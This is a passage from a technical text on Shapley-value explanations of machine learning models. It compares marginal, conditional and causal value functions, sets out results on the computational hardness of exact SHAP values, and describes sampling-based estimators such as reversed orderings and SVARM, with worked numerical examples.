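| $x_1$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
| $x_2$ | $(0,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
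| $3x_1-2x_2$ | $(3,\,-2)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |

The marginal values correctly describe three different formulas, which is useful to somebody debugging the program. But which formula training produces may be an accident, since no real data could favour one over another. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues more generally that baseline and marginal methods overemphasise a model's algebraic structure at the expense of its statistical structure. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, adds that a model's output at implausible combinations has little practical relevance. A dishonest developer can also exploit marginal methods' use of unrealistic inputs by building a model that behaves differently on them.

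### Unused and duplicate features

Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then explained the model's predictions with body mass index added as a fifth player. Body mass index received credit, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model that excludes a sensitive feature may still depend on it through correlated features, but they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

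Sundararajan and Najmi reach the opposite conclusion. In their diabetes model, a lasso kept three of ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor who saw a non-zero attribution for a forbidden feature might conclude that the model uses it. The attribution does show that the feature helps predict the model's output, which may also matter to the auditor, but it doesn't on its own show whether the model uses the feature.

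Once unused features can receive credit, somebody has to decide which features count as players. Kumar and colleagues show how much this matters by adding an exact duplicate. Call the features $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ is a copy of $B$. Whichever copy arrives second adds nothing, because its value is already known. The conditional Shapley values become

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\big[v(A)-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac23\big[v(AB)-v(B)\big]$$

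$$\phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\big[v(B)-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(AB)-v(A)\big]$$

Feature $A$ comes before both copies in a third of the orders and after at least one of them in the other two thirds. Without the duplicate, each weight would be one half.

Suppose the dataset in the income example contains spending twice. Under the conditional value function, income's attribution falls from 0.6 to 0.47 and each spending column gets 0.27. The two columns together then get more than income, although the model uses only income. Further copies would push income's attribution down towards 0.2. Under the marginal value function, income still gets 1 and every copy of spending gets 0.

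Kumar and colleagues apply the result to fairness audits. If $B$ is a sensitive feature and $C$ is a non-sensitive feature perfectly correlated with it, auditing with both as players will produce different figures from auditing with only one, even though the model is effectively the same.

### Estimating conditional values

The marginal value function needs only a set of background rows, while the conditional one needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones for every coalition except the empty and full ones. With ten features, there are 1,022 such coalitions.

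Taking the average over exactly matching rows fails on continuous data. If no other row shares any of the instance's values, every coalition with at least one member matches only the instance itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then get equal shares. The attributions in the income example would be $(0.5,0.5)$, and an added column of random numbers would get a third of the total. Averaging over rows close to the instance avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a row has to be.

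Aas and colleagues proposed several estimators. The first treats the features as jointly normal, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ taken from the training data. The absent features, given the present ones, are then also normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

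We draw values from this distribution, run the model on each and average the outputs. In the income example, the formula gives income a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36 when spending is 1.

The second estimator, the Gaussian copula, suits features with skewed or otherwise non-normal distributions. It converts each feature to a normal scale according to its rank in the data, draws samples using the same formulas, and converts them back to the original scale. It still assumes that the features depend on one another as normal variables do.

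The third estimator makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It weights each training row by its similarity to the instance on the present features,

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance that takes the features' scales and correlations into account, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight declines. With $\sigma=0.1$, a person whose spending is 0.9 gets a weight of 0.61, and a person whose spending is 0.5 gets almost none. In the income example, with plenty of data, the estimate of $a$ approaches $0.8/(1+\sigma^2)$. That is 0.79 for $\sigma=0.1$, 0.4 for $\sigma=1$, and close to zero for a very large $\sigma$. Widening the neighbourhood thus turns a conditional attribution gradually into a marginal one.

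Aas and colleagues tested these estimators on simulated data with three and ten features, for which they could compute the true conditional values. The original KernelSHAP, which uses the marginal approximation, did well when the features were independent, but every alternative outperformed it as the correlation grew. For their simplest case, a model that adds three normal features with equal correlations, we calculate that marginal values differ from conditional ones by 0.31 on average at a correlation of 0.5, where the conditional values have an average size of about 1. The similarity weights worked best when only a few features were present, and the normal and copula methods worked better when there were more. A fourth, combined estimator therefore uses similarity weights for coalitions of up to three features and either the normal or the copula method for larger ones.

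Janzing and colleagues ran similar tests and got the opposite result. In one, they repeatedly picked four random features from a dataset of smartphone movements, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared the output of both kinds of software with $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. The marginal values were much closer. But that formula is the marginal attribution, and the other study's target was the conditional one. Each group measured error against the quantity it had already argued for, so neither result shows which quantity to use.

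In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye and colleagues trained neural networks to do the estimation for data with many features, such as images. The data manifold is the region of the input space where real data lie. One of their two methods generates realistic values for the absent features. An encoder compresses complete inputs into a short code, a decoder turns codes back into inputs, and a second encoder learns to infer the code from the present features alone. The decoder then turns the inferred codes into complete inputs that should be compatible with those features.

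Their other method estimates the value function directly. It hides random features of each training input and trains a new network to predict the original model's output from the rest. Training penalises squared error, so the best possible network returns the conditional expectation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) did this for an image classifier, training the new network on randomly masked images for 20 passes through the data to match the classifier's output on the unmasked images.

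Either way, the explanation depends on a second model, which has its own errors. Kumar and colleagues object that this second model describes relationships in the data that the model being explained may not have learned. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on many tables. Such a model can make predictions for a new table without further training, so the analyst might not have to fit a separate model for every coalition.

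### What the causal versions need to know

Users can estimate a conditional distribution from data alone, but the causal versions need information that often cannot be learned from data. For example, two jointly normal features with a correlation of 0.8 can have the same distribution whether $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or $x_2$ causes $x_1$, so the user has to get the causal direction from another source.

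Asymmetric Shapley values need the least. They replace the equal weighting of orders with weights $w(r)$ that add up to 1:

$$\phi_i=\sum_r w(r)\Big[v(P_i^r\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^r)\Big]$$

The user gives zero weight to orders that contradict what is known, such as those that put an effect before its cause. Knowing a single cause is enough to exclude some orders, and the rest get equal weight. The resulting rule satisfies every axiom except symmetry. Putting causes first favours remote causes, which get credit for everything they pass on, while putting effects first favours immediate causes. The result depends heavily on which orders the user allows. In the income example, a user who puts $x_2$ first gets $(0.2,0.8)$, and one who puts $x_1$ first gets $(1,0)$. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity a significant limitation.

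They accept, however, that the method deals with duplicate features. If $C$ is an effect of its twin $B$, it always comes after $B$ and gets nothing, and they say that $A$ and $B$ then keep the values they would have had without it. The claim about $A$ and $B$ is wrong when the permitted orders have equal weight, because $A$ comes before $B$ in only one of the three orders in which $B$ precedes $C$. In the income example, the copy of spending gets zero, but income still falls from 0.6 to 0.47, and the original spending column gets the other 0.53. To restore the original values, the user would have to give the order $A,B,C$ half of the total weight.

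*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) introduced the causal value function, which keeps all the orders and puts the causal knowledge into the game. The resulting attributions describe a feature's total effect on the prediction, including any effect through other features. When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the 0.4 attributed to $x_2$ is entirely indirect, since the model doesn't use $x_2$. The user again needs a partial causal order, and must also know why features that the order doesn't separate are correlated. In the *shapr* package, the user arranges the features into groups from causes to effects and states for each group whether hidden factors account for the correlations inside it. If they do, setting one feature doesn't affect the rest of its group. If not, the method assumes that the features influence one another, and setting one has the same effect on the rest of the group as observing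 it.

For two features in a single group, these answers lead to $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.4)$. Asymmetric values have no order to impose here, so they give $(0.6,0.4)$ in both cases. This supports Heskes and colleagues' claim that their method incorporates causal knowledge more directly and robustly.

Shapley Flow (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) requires a complete causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. For each feature, it also needs a function that computes the feature from its causes, which the analyst can estimate from data once the graph is specified. The method assigns credit to the arrows instead of the features. Suppose $x_2$ causes $x_1$, and we compare the instance with a baseline of zero. The arrow from $x_1$ to the prediction gets the full point of credit. Of that point, 0.8 reaches $x_1$ along the arrow from $x_2$, and 0.2 comes from whatever else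 determines $x_1$. These credits show both that the model uses only $x_1$ and that most of $x_1$'s value came from $x_2$, which no single pair of feature attributions can show.

The do-Shapley values that Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022 divide up the expected real-world outcome when we set the features, rather than a model's prediction. Suppose $x_2$ causes both $x_1$ and the outcome, and $x_1$ has no effect on the outcome. A model may predict well from $x_1$ alone, and its marginal attributions at our instance would be $(1,0)$. If the outcome equals $x_2$ plus random noise, the do-Shapley values are $(0,1)$. To compute them, the user needs a causal graph that includes the outcome as well as the features and shows where hidden common causes may exist. The user must also be able to work out the effect of setting each coalition from the graph and observational data, which some graphs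 don't allow. A 2025 paper, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, reduces the work by using one fitted causal model to estimate these effects for every coalition, but the method still requires a graph.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) goes further and argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context, which few deployed systems have. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including baseline, marginal and conditional ones, for tasks such as fraud detection. They left out the causal and on-manifold versions because these need generative models or assumptions that often don't fit systems that must process many cases with little delay.

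## The computational complexity of exact Shapley values

Once we have chosen a value function, the Shapley formula needs the values of all $2^d$ coalitions. Under the marginal value function, each one takes a run of the model for every background row. All the features share the same coalition values, so the total is $2^d$ times the number of rows. This table assumes 100 background rows and a computer that runs the model a million times a second:

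| Features | Coalitions | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 30 hours |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 1.27 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more features in the same time. The practical limit on the number of features is lower if each coalition needs a newly fitted model. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, put it at around ten for dividing a regression's $R^2$ among its features.

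Some games have a shortcut for computing Shapley values. In the taxicab game, features worth 6, 12 and 30 had Shapley values of 2, 5 and 23. We can get these by sorting the features by worth, then dividing the first 6 points equally among all three, dividing the next 6 equally between the top two, and giving the last 18 to the top one. Whether a prediction has a similar shortcut depends on both the model and the value function.

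### Counting problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. If $d$ is the number of features, doubling $d$ multiplies a running time of $d^3$ by eight but squares a running time of $2^d$.

The class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many choices make the formula true. Counting is at least as hard, since the count also shows whether there are any solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P, and NP-hard if the same is true for NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard or NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists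 doubt that one exists.

Computing Shapley values involves counting even in simple games. In a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which their votes bring the total up to the quota. Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing this value is #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and belongs to #P.

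The difficulty comes from large vote counts. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, note that dynamic programming can solve these games in time that depends on the size of the vote counts. Such an algorithm adds players one at a time and counts the coalitions with each combination of size and vote total. With 100 players and 1,000 votes between them, computing one player's value takes about 10 million additions. With vote counts 30 digits long, there are far too many possible totals to record.

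### From expected outputs to SHAP values

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, if the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its expected output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. This result explains most of what we know about the complexity of SHAP for individual models. It covers both marginal and conditional values, which are the same when the features are independent.

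One direction follows from efficiency, since subtracting the sum of the attributions from the prediction gives the expected output. If the expected output is hard to compute, so are the SHAP values.

The other direction is more surprising, because a few expected outputs replace the values of $2^d$ coalitions. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, every feature of the instance is 1, and $p_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ equals 1. We can describe the proof in terms of coin tosses:

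1. To find the attribution of feature $i$, fix it at 1 and then at 0. This gives two models, $f_1$ and $f_0$, of the other $d-1$ features. Adding feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ changes its value by $(1-p_i)\big(E[f_1\mid x_S]-E[f_0\mid x_S]\big)$.
2. The Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size. For each of the two models, which we call $g$ in turn, we therefore need only the totals $T_k=\sum_{|S|=k}E[g\mid x_S]$, one for each size $k$.
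3. Pick a positive number $z$ and toss a biased coin for each of the other features. With probability $z/(1+z)$, set the feature to 1, and otherwise draw it as usual. The features are still independent, but feature $j$ now equals 1 with probability $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$. Write $E_z[g]$ for the expected output under these new probabilities.
4. The coins also pick a random coalition, the set of features they fix at 1. Each coalition of size $k$ has probability $z^k/(1+z)^{d-1}$, so

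$$(1+z)^{d-1}E_z[g]=\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}T_k\,z^k$$

5. The right-hand side has $d$ unknown totals. Computing the left-hand side for $d$ different values of $z$ gives $d$ linear equations, which always have a single solution.
6. Weight the totals for $f_1$ and $f_0$ by coalition size to get the attribution:

$$\phi_i=(1-p_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\big(T_k^{(1)}-T_k^{(0)}\big)$$

The earlier model returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the first input, $f_1$ is always 1 and $f_0$ equals the second input. Setting $z=1$ raises the second input's probability of being 1 to 3/4, and $z=2$ raises it to 5/6. The equations for $f_0$ are $T_0+T_1=2\times\tfrac34$ and $T_0+2T_1=3\times\tfrac56$, so $T_0=\tfrac12$ and $T_1=1$. For $f_1$, both totals are 1. The attribution is $\tfrac12\big[\tfrac12(1-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12(1-1)\big]=\tfrac18$,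 the same as before.

The procedure requires $2d$ expected outputs per feature. With 30 features, that is 1,800 expected outputs in total, compared with about a billion coalitions. Van den Broeck and colleagues handle features with more than two possible values by replacing each with a binary feature that indicates whether its value matches the instance's.

### Models with easy and hard expected outputs

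The expected output of a linear regression is its prediction for the average row. For a decision tree, it is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf. If the features are independent, that probability is a product of one factor per feature. If an ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs, its expected output is the sum or average of their expected outputs.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for computing exact SHAP values for certain Boolean circuits, which compute a yes-or-no answer using AND, OR and NOT gates. The two inputs to each AND gate must depend on different features, so their probabilities multiply. The two inputs to each OR gate must never both be true, so their probabilities add. One pass through the circuit then gives the expected output. Dropping either condition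 makes computing SHAP values #P-hard.

Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that its expected output is #P-hard to compute, even when the features are binary and every combination of their values is equally likely. Their proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. With very large weights, the curve is almost a step, so the average output is close to the share of inputs whose weighted sum passes a threshold. Finding that share requires counting those inputs.

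This result applies only to the probability. The log-odds of a logistic regression are the weighted sum itself, so their SHAP values are as easy to compute as those of any linear model. An analyst can avoid the hard problem by explaining the log-odds, but the attributions will then add up to a difference in log-odds, not in probability.

### Why background rows make trees easy

The reduction also applies to marginal Shapley values when features are dependent, as real features usually are. With a single background row, each absent feature has one possible value, so the coin tosses set each feature separately to either the instance's value or the row's value. We can therefore apply the reduction to one row at a time and, by additivity, average the results. If a model's expected output is easy to compute under independence, so are its marginal Shapley values on a finite set of background rows.

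Exact Shapley values for tree models can be computed without enumerating every coalition. For a given background row and branch of a tree, some features may have to come from the instance because the row's values would fail the branch's tests, and others may have to come from the row. A coalition reaches the leaf at the end of the branch only if it contains every feature in the first group and none in the second. The branch's contribution to each Shapley value depends only on the sizes of these two groups and the leaf's value. With 1,000 trees of 32 branches each and 100 background rows, there are 3.2 million such calculations, even if the data have hundreds of features. TreeSHAP uses this kind of structure.

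The shortcut fails when the trees decide by majority vote. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that computing SHAP values for such an ensemble is NP-hard even with a single baseline. Their proof starts from a logical formula with $m$ clauses, all of which must be true. They build one tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause is true and an extra feature equals 1, and add $m-1$ trees that always vote no. A yes majority therefore requires all $m$ clause trees to vote yes. The instance is all 1s and the baseline is all 0s, so every assignment of true and false to the variables corresponds to a coalition of features. The extra feature's attribution is positive if some assignment satisfies the formula and zero otherwise.

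The same paper uses weighted majority games to show that exact Shapley values are also hard to compute for neural networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units, with a single baseline. One such unit with large weights can approximate the game's step from 0 to 1 as closely as we like. A single sigmoid unit is a logistic regression, so a small background sample doesn't make the computation easy for logistic regression either.

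In this table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that nobody expects one:

| Model | Independent features | Marginal values, background rows | Conditional values, same rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Decision tree | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Tree ensemble, summed or averaged | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Boolean circuit with both conditions | Easy | Easy | Hard |
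| Tree ensemble, majority vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Logistic regression, probability | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Making a network shallower doesn't necessarily make its exact Shapley values easier to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or +1. Marginal Shapley values for these networks are hard to compute even with one hidden layer, but take polynomial time if the number of units per layer, $W$, is fixed. The computation grows as $R^W$, where $R$ limits the thresholds at which units switch on. If $R$ is 10, that factor is 1,000 for a width of 3 but $10^{30}$ for a width of 30, so the result is useful only for very narrow networks.

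### Dependent features

Conditional values can be hard even when the model is trivial. Suppose a model returns 1 if an applicant owns a home and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the other features depend on home ownership but are independent of one another among owners and among non-owners. Statisticians call this a naive Bayes distribution. When ownership is absent from a coalition, the coalition's value is the probability of ownership given the features that are present:

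$$v(S)=\sigma\Big(a+\sum_{j\in S}b_j\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression, $a$ is the log-odds that a random applicant owns a home, and $b_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ indicates ownership. The Shapley formula averages this curve over all coalitions, much as it does in the hard problem for logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the conditional values are NP-hard to compute. The marginal values need no computation because they assign all the credit to ownership.

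They also proved that computing conditional Shapley values from a table of data is #P-hard, even though one pass through the table gives the expected output of any model. Each coalition's value is an average over the rows that match the instance on the coalition's features. Different coalitions can match different rows, so there may be exponentially many averages to compute.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) shows that conditional Shapley values for decision trees can be computed in polynomial time if the features form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. Once a feature's value is known, earlier features give no further information about later ones, so the calculation splits into pieces. If the chain is hidden and we see only features that depend on its states, conditional values become hard to compute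 again, but Marzouk and colleagues proved that marginal values for trees and linear models remain easy to compute.

### Hard to compute exactly, but possible to estimate

These hardness results concern computing exact values for the hardest models in a class. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice. They report that the best solvers for one family of such problems, mixed-integer linear programs, are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

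Computing a Shapley value exactly can also require far more precision than an explanation needs. For example, if the voting trees are built from a logical formula with 50 variables, and the only assignment that satisfies it makes 25 of them true, the extra feature contributes to just one of the $2^{50}$ coalitions and its Shapley value is about $1.6\times10^{-16}$. An estimate of zero would wrongly imply that the formula has no solution, but it would still explain the prediction very well. For marginal Shapley values of a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, the number of random feature orders needed to estimate one feature's value to within, say, 0.01 doesn't grow with the number of features.

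A small absolute error may still be a large relative one. Arenas and colleagues studied formulas that are true if all the conditions in at least one of several groups hold. A fast randomized algorithm can estimate the number of solutions of such a formula to within any chosen percentage, but they proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no comparable algorithm exists for its SHAP values. Even deciding which of two features has the larger SHAP value is hard for these formulas. An estimator can therefore give every value to within 0.01 and still put two features with close values in the wrong order.

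Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, look for guaranteed bounds on a neural network's SHAP values. Their algorithm sorts coalitions into groups according to which features they must include or exclude. It uses methods from neural network verification to find limits on a feature's marginal contribution across a whole group, without evaluating each coalition. If a group's definition settles $s$ features, $r$ of them as included, the coalitions in it have a total Shapley weight of

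$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

In the loan example, income's marginal contributions range from 20 to 35, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. Splitting the coalitions by whether they contain debt gives two groups, each with a weight of one half. Income always adds 20 when debt is absent and between 26 and 35 when debt is present, so its value must be between 23 and 27.5. Splitting the second group by credit history gives exactly 26. For a real network, the limits on each group may be looser, and more splits may be necessary.

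For a linear model, the algorithm finishes without splitting, but in the worst case it must separate every coalition. In experiments on tabular and image data, it handled search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods. Boetius and colleagues also use it to measure the errors of SHAP estimators on networks that were previously too large for exact computation.

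## Estimating Shapley values by sampling orderings

The Shapley value is an average over all $d!$ orderings of the features, so we can estimate it from a random sample of orderings. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace the idea to 1960, when Mann and Shapley applied it to voting in the electoral college. The procedure is short:

1. Draw an ordering at random, with every ordering equally likely.
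2. Starting with no features present, add them one at a time in that order and record each change in $v$.
3. Repeat with new orderings and average each feature's contributions.

One pass through an ordering evaluates $d+1$ coalitions and gives a new contribution for every feature. Each value between the first and last is used twice, as the end of one step and the start of the next, so a pass needs about half as many evaluations as computing every contribution separately. The base value and the prediction are the same in every pass, so later passes need only $d-1$ new values. With 30 features and 100 background rows, each later pass takes 2,900 model runs.

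The contributions in any ordering add up to the correct total, so local accuracy holds after a single pass, even if the individual attributions are far from their true values.

In the loan example, income's contributions in the six orderings (20, 20, 26, 35, 20 and 35 points) have a variance of 45 and a standard deviation of about 6.7. The average over $n$ independent orderings has a standard error of about $6.7/\sqrt n$, which is 0.67 points for 100 orderings and half that for 400.

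### Reversed orderings

A cheap improvement is to follow each ordering with its reverse. The coalitions in the second pass are the complements of those in the first, so this is a form of paired sampling. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a feature's contributions and $\rho$ is the correlation between its contributions in an ordering and in the reverse, then $n$ orderings arranged in pairs give

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+\rho)$$

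A feature that comes early in one ordering comes late in the other. Income adds 20 points when it comes first and 35 when it comes last, so its correlation is −0.8 and pairing cuts the variance fivefold. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 0.30 instead of 0.67. This table gives the variance multiplied by the number of orderings:

| Feature | Independent orderings | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
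| Income | 45 | 9 |
| Debt | 45 | 9 |
| Credit history | 18 | 9 |

The last column is the same for all three features because the only remaining error comes from the 9-point interaction among all three. In any ordering, the last member of a group to arrive gets the group's whole interaction. For an interaction between two features, the reverse ordering gives it to the other feature, so averaging an ordering and its reverse splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. For the three-feature interaction, such a pair gives 4.5 points each to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one, whereas the Shapley value gives 3 to each. If a game has no interactions among three or more features, one pair gives the exact Shapley values.

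Pairing each ordering with its reverse can also increase the variance. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least two of three features, and 0 otherwise. The second feature added always receives the full value of 1, and it is also second in the reverse ordering. The reverse ordering therefore adds no information, so pairing doubles the variance compared with the same number of independent orderings.

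Some estimators draw coalitions individually instead of walking through orderings. For these, *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves that pairing each coalition with its complement lowers the mean squared error if the product of their values is positive on average. A model that outputs positive probabilities always meets this condition.

### How many orderings are enough

A standard error describes typical errors. To bound the chance of a large one, suppose a feature's contributions always lie in an interval of width $R$, and let $X$ be the error from using a single ordering. Hoeffding's lemma states that $E[e^{tX}]\le e^{t^2R^2/8}$ for any $t$. For $n$ independent orderings and any positive $t$, Markov's inequality then gives

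$$P(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-tn\varepsilon}\big(E[e^{tX}]\big)^n\le \exp\!\Big(-tn\varepsilon+\frac{nt^2R^2}{8}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=4\varepsilon/R^2$. Underestimates obey the same bound, so

$$P(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/R^2}$$

To keep this probability below $\delta$, it is enough to use

$$n\ge\frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

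Income's contributions range from 20 to 35, so $R=15$. This formula gives 415 orderings for an error below 1 point with 95% confidence. A normal approximation based on the standard deviation of 6.7 gives 173. The bound is higher because it uses only the range, so it has to hold for any distribution within that range.

For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, contributions can run from −1 to 1, so $R=2$. Keeping the error below 0.01 with 95% confidence then requires about 74,000 orderings. With 30 features and 100 background rows, that is 214 million model runs, or about three and a half minutes at a million runs a second, compared with 30 hours for exact computation. Most features need far fewer orderings, because their contributions vary much less than the bound allows. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the normal approximation gives about 100 orderings.

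These figures are for one feature. To cover all $d$ features at once, we can replace $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2d/\delta)$, which nearly doubles the number of orderings for 30 features. For estimators that draw coalitions individually, Li and colleagues remove the added $\ln d$ by bounding the length of the error vector instead of each error separately.

### Stratified sampling and the multilinear extension

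Much of the variation in a feature's contributions comes from its position in the ordering. Stratified sampling removes this variation by sampling each position separately and averaging the results. Income always adds 20 points in first place and 35 in last place. In second place, it adds 26 after debt or 20 after credit history, with a variance of 9. Averaging one contribution from each position therefore gives an estimate with a variance of $9/3^2=1$, compared with 15 for the average of three contributions from random orderings. If we know roughly how much the contributions vary at each position, we can draw more samples where they vary most.

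The drawback is that each contribution is chosen for one feature at one position, so one pass through an ordering no longer gives a contribution for every feature. The version that Mitchell and colleagues tested needs at least $2d^2$ contributions, or about 23,000 for the 107 features of their census dataset. They omitted the method for that dataset and for another with 90 features.

Owen's multilinear extension, from 1972, replaces positions with arrival times. Let every feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $q$, each of the others is already present with probability $q$, independently of the rest. Writing $e_i(q)$ for the expected contribution at that time,

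$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq$$

For income in the loan example, $e_I(q)=20+6q+9q^2$. The coefficients are income's own effect, its interaction with debt and the three-way interaction, and the integral is $20+3+3=26$. An estimator samples coalitions at several values of $q$ and approximates the integral from the results. This introduces an error that more sampling at the same values can't remove. With $q$ at 0, ½ and 1, the trapezoid rule gives 26.375 even if we know $e_I$ exactly at all three.

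### Reusing every coalition

In a pass through an ordering, each evaluation contributes to the estimates of at most two features. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, get more from each one by splitting the Shapley value into two averages:

$$\phi_i=\underbrace{\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S\cup\{i\})}_{\phi_i^+}-\underbrace{\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S)}_{\phi_i^-}$$

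The weights $w_S$ are the usual Shapley weights. For income, the averages are 63.5 with income present and 37.5 with it absent. A single coalition value can now contribute to many estimates. For example, the 56 points for income and debt together count toward the "present" averages of both features and the "absent" average of credit history.

Wang and Jia called this principle maximum sample reuse when they applied it to the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, so one random coalition can update every feature's estimate. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so drawing all coalitions with equal probability would give the wrong weights. The SVARM algorithm of Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore alternates between two distributions. For the "present" averages, it draws size $s$ with probability $1/(sH_d)$, where $H_d=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1d$, and then a random coalition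 of that size. A given feature belongs to that coalition with probability $s/d$, so the factors of $s$ cancel and every size gets equal weight among the coalitions that contain the feature. For the "absent" averages, it replaces $s$ with $d-s$ in the size probability.

After a warm-up of $2d$ evaluations, the variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\le\frac{2H_d}{m-2d}\big(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2\big)$$

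where $m$ is the budget and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of the coalition values in the two averages. The harmonic number $H_d$ grows only logarithmically with $d$. Sampling independent orderings gives a variance of about $\sigma^2 d/m$, which grows linearly. The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because $\sigma^2$ measures the variation in contributions and the other two measure the variation in coalition values. For 100 features and a large budget, SVARM's bound is the smaller only if $\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2$ is less than about ten times $\sigma^2$. With a linear model, a feature contributes the same amount in every ordering, so one pass is exact while SVARM still has sampling error. SVARM's attributions also need not add up to the prediction minus the base value.

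Stratified SVARM keeps separate averages for each coalition size, so every evaluation can update the estimates for all the features. It evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions exactly. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that, for a wide range of estimators, the main part of the mean squared error is a variance divided by $m$. This is the variance of what remains after subtracting a simpler approximation of the value function. Averaging within groups helps because it subtracts such an approximation implicitly.

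Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the algorithms on artificial games and on three 14-feature prediction tasks using film reviews, images and census records. Stratified SVARM clearly beat ordinary sampling of orderings on the artificial games. A variant that never draws the same coalition twice roughly matched KernelSHAP, a regression-based estimator, on the prediction tasks.

### Spreading the orderings out

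Random orderings can resemble one another, which wastes evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues tried several ways of choosing more varied ones. One of these, kernel herding, compares orderings by counting the pairs of features that they put in opposite order. At each step, it picks the candidate least similar to the orderings already chosen. Under certain conditions, its error after $n$ orderings falls in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for random sampling.

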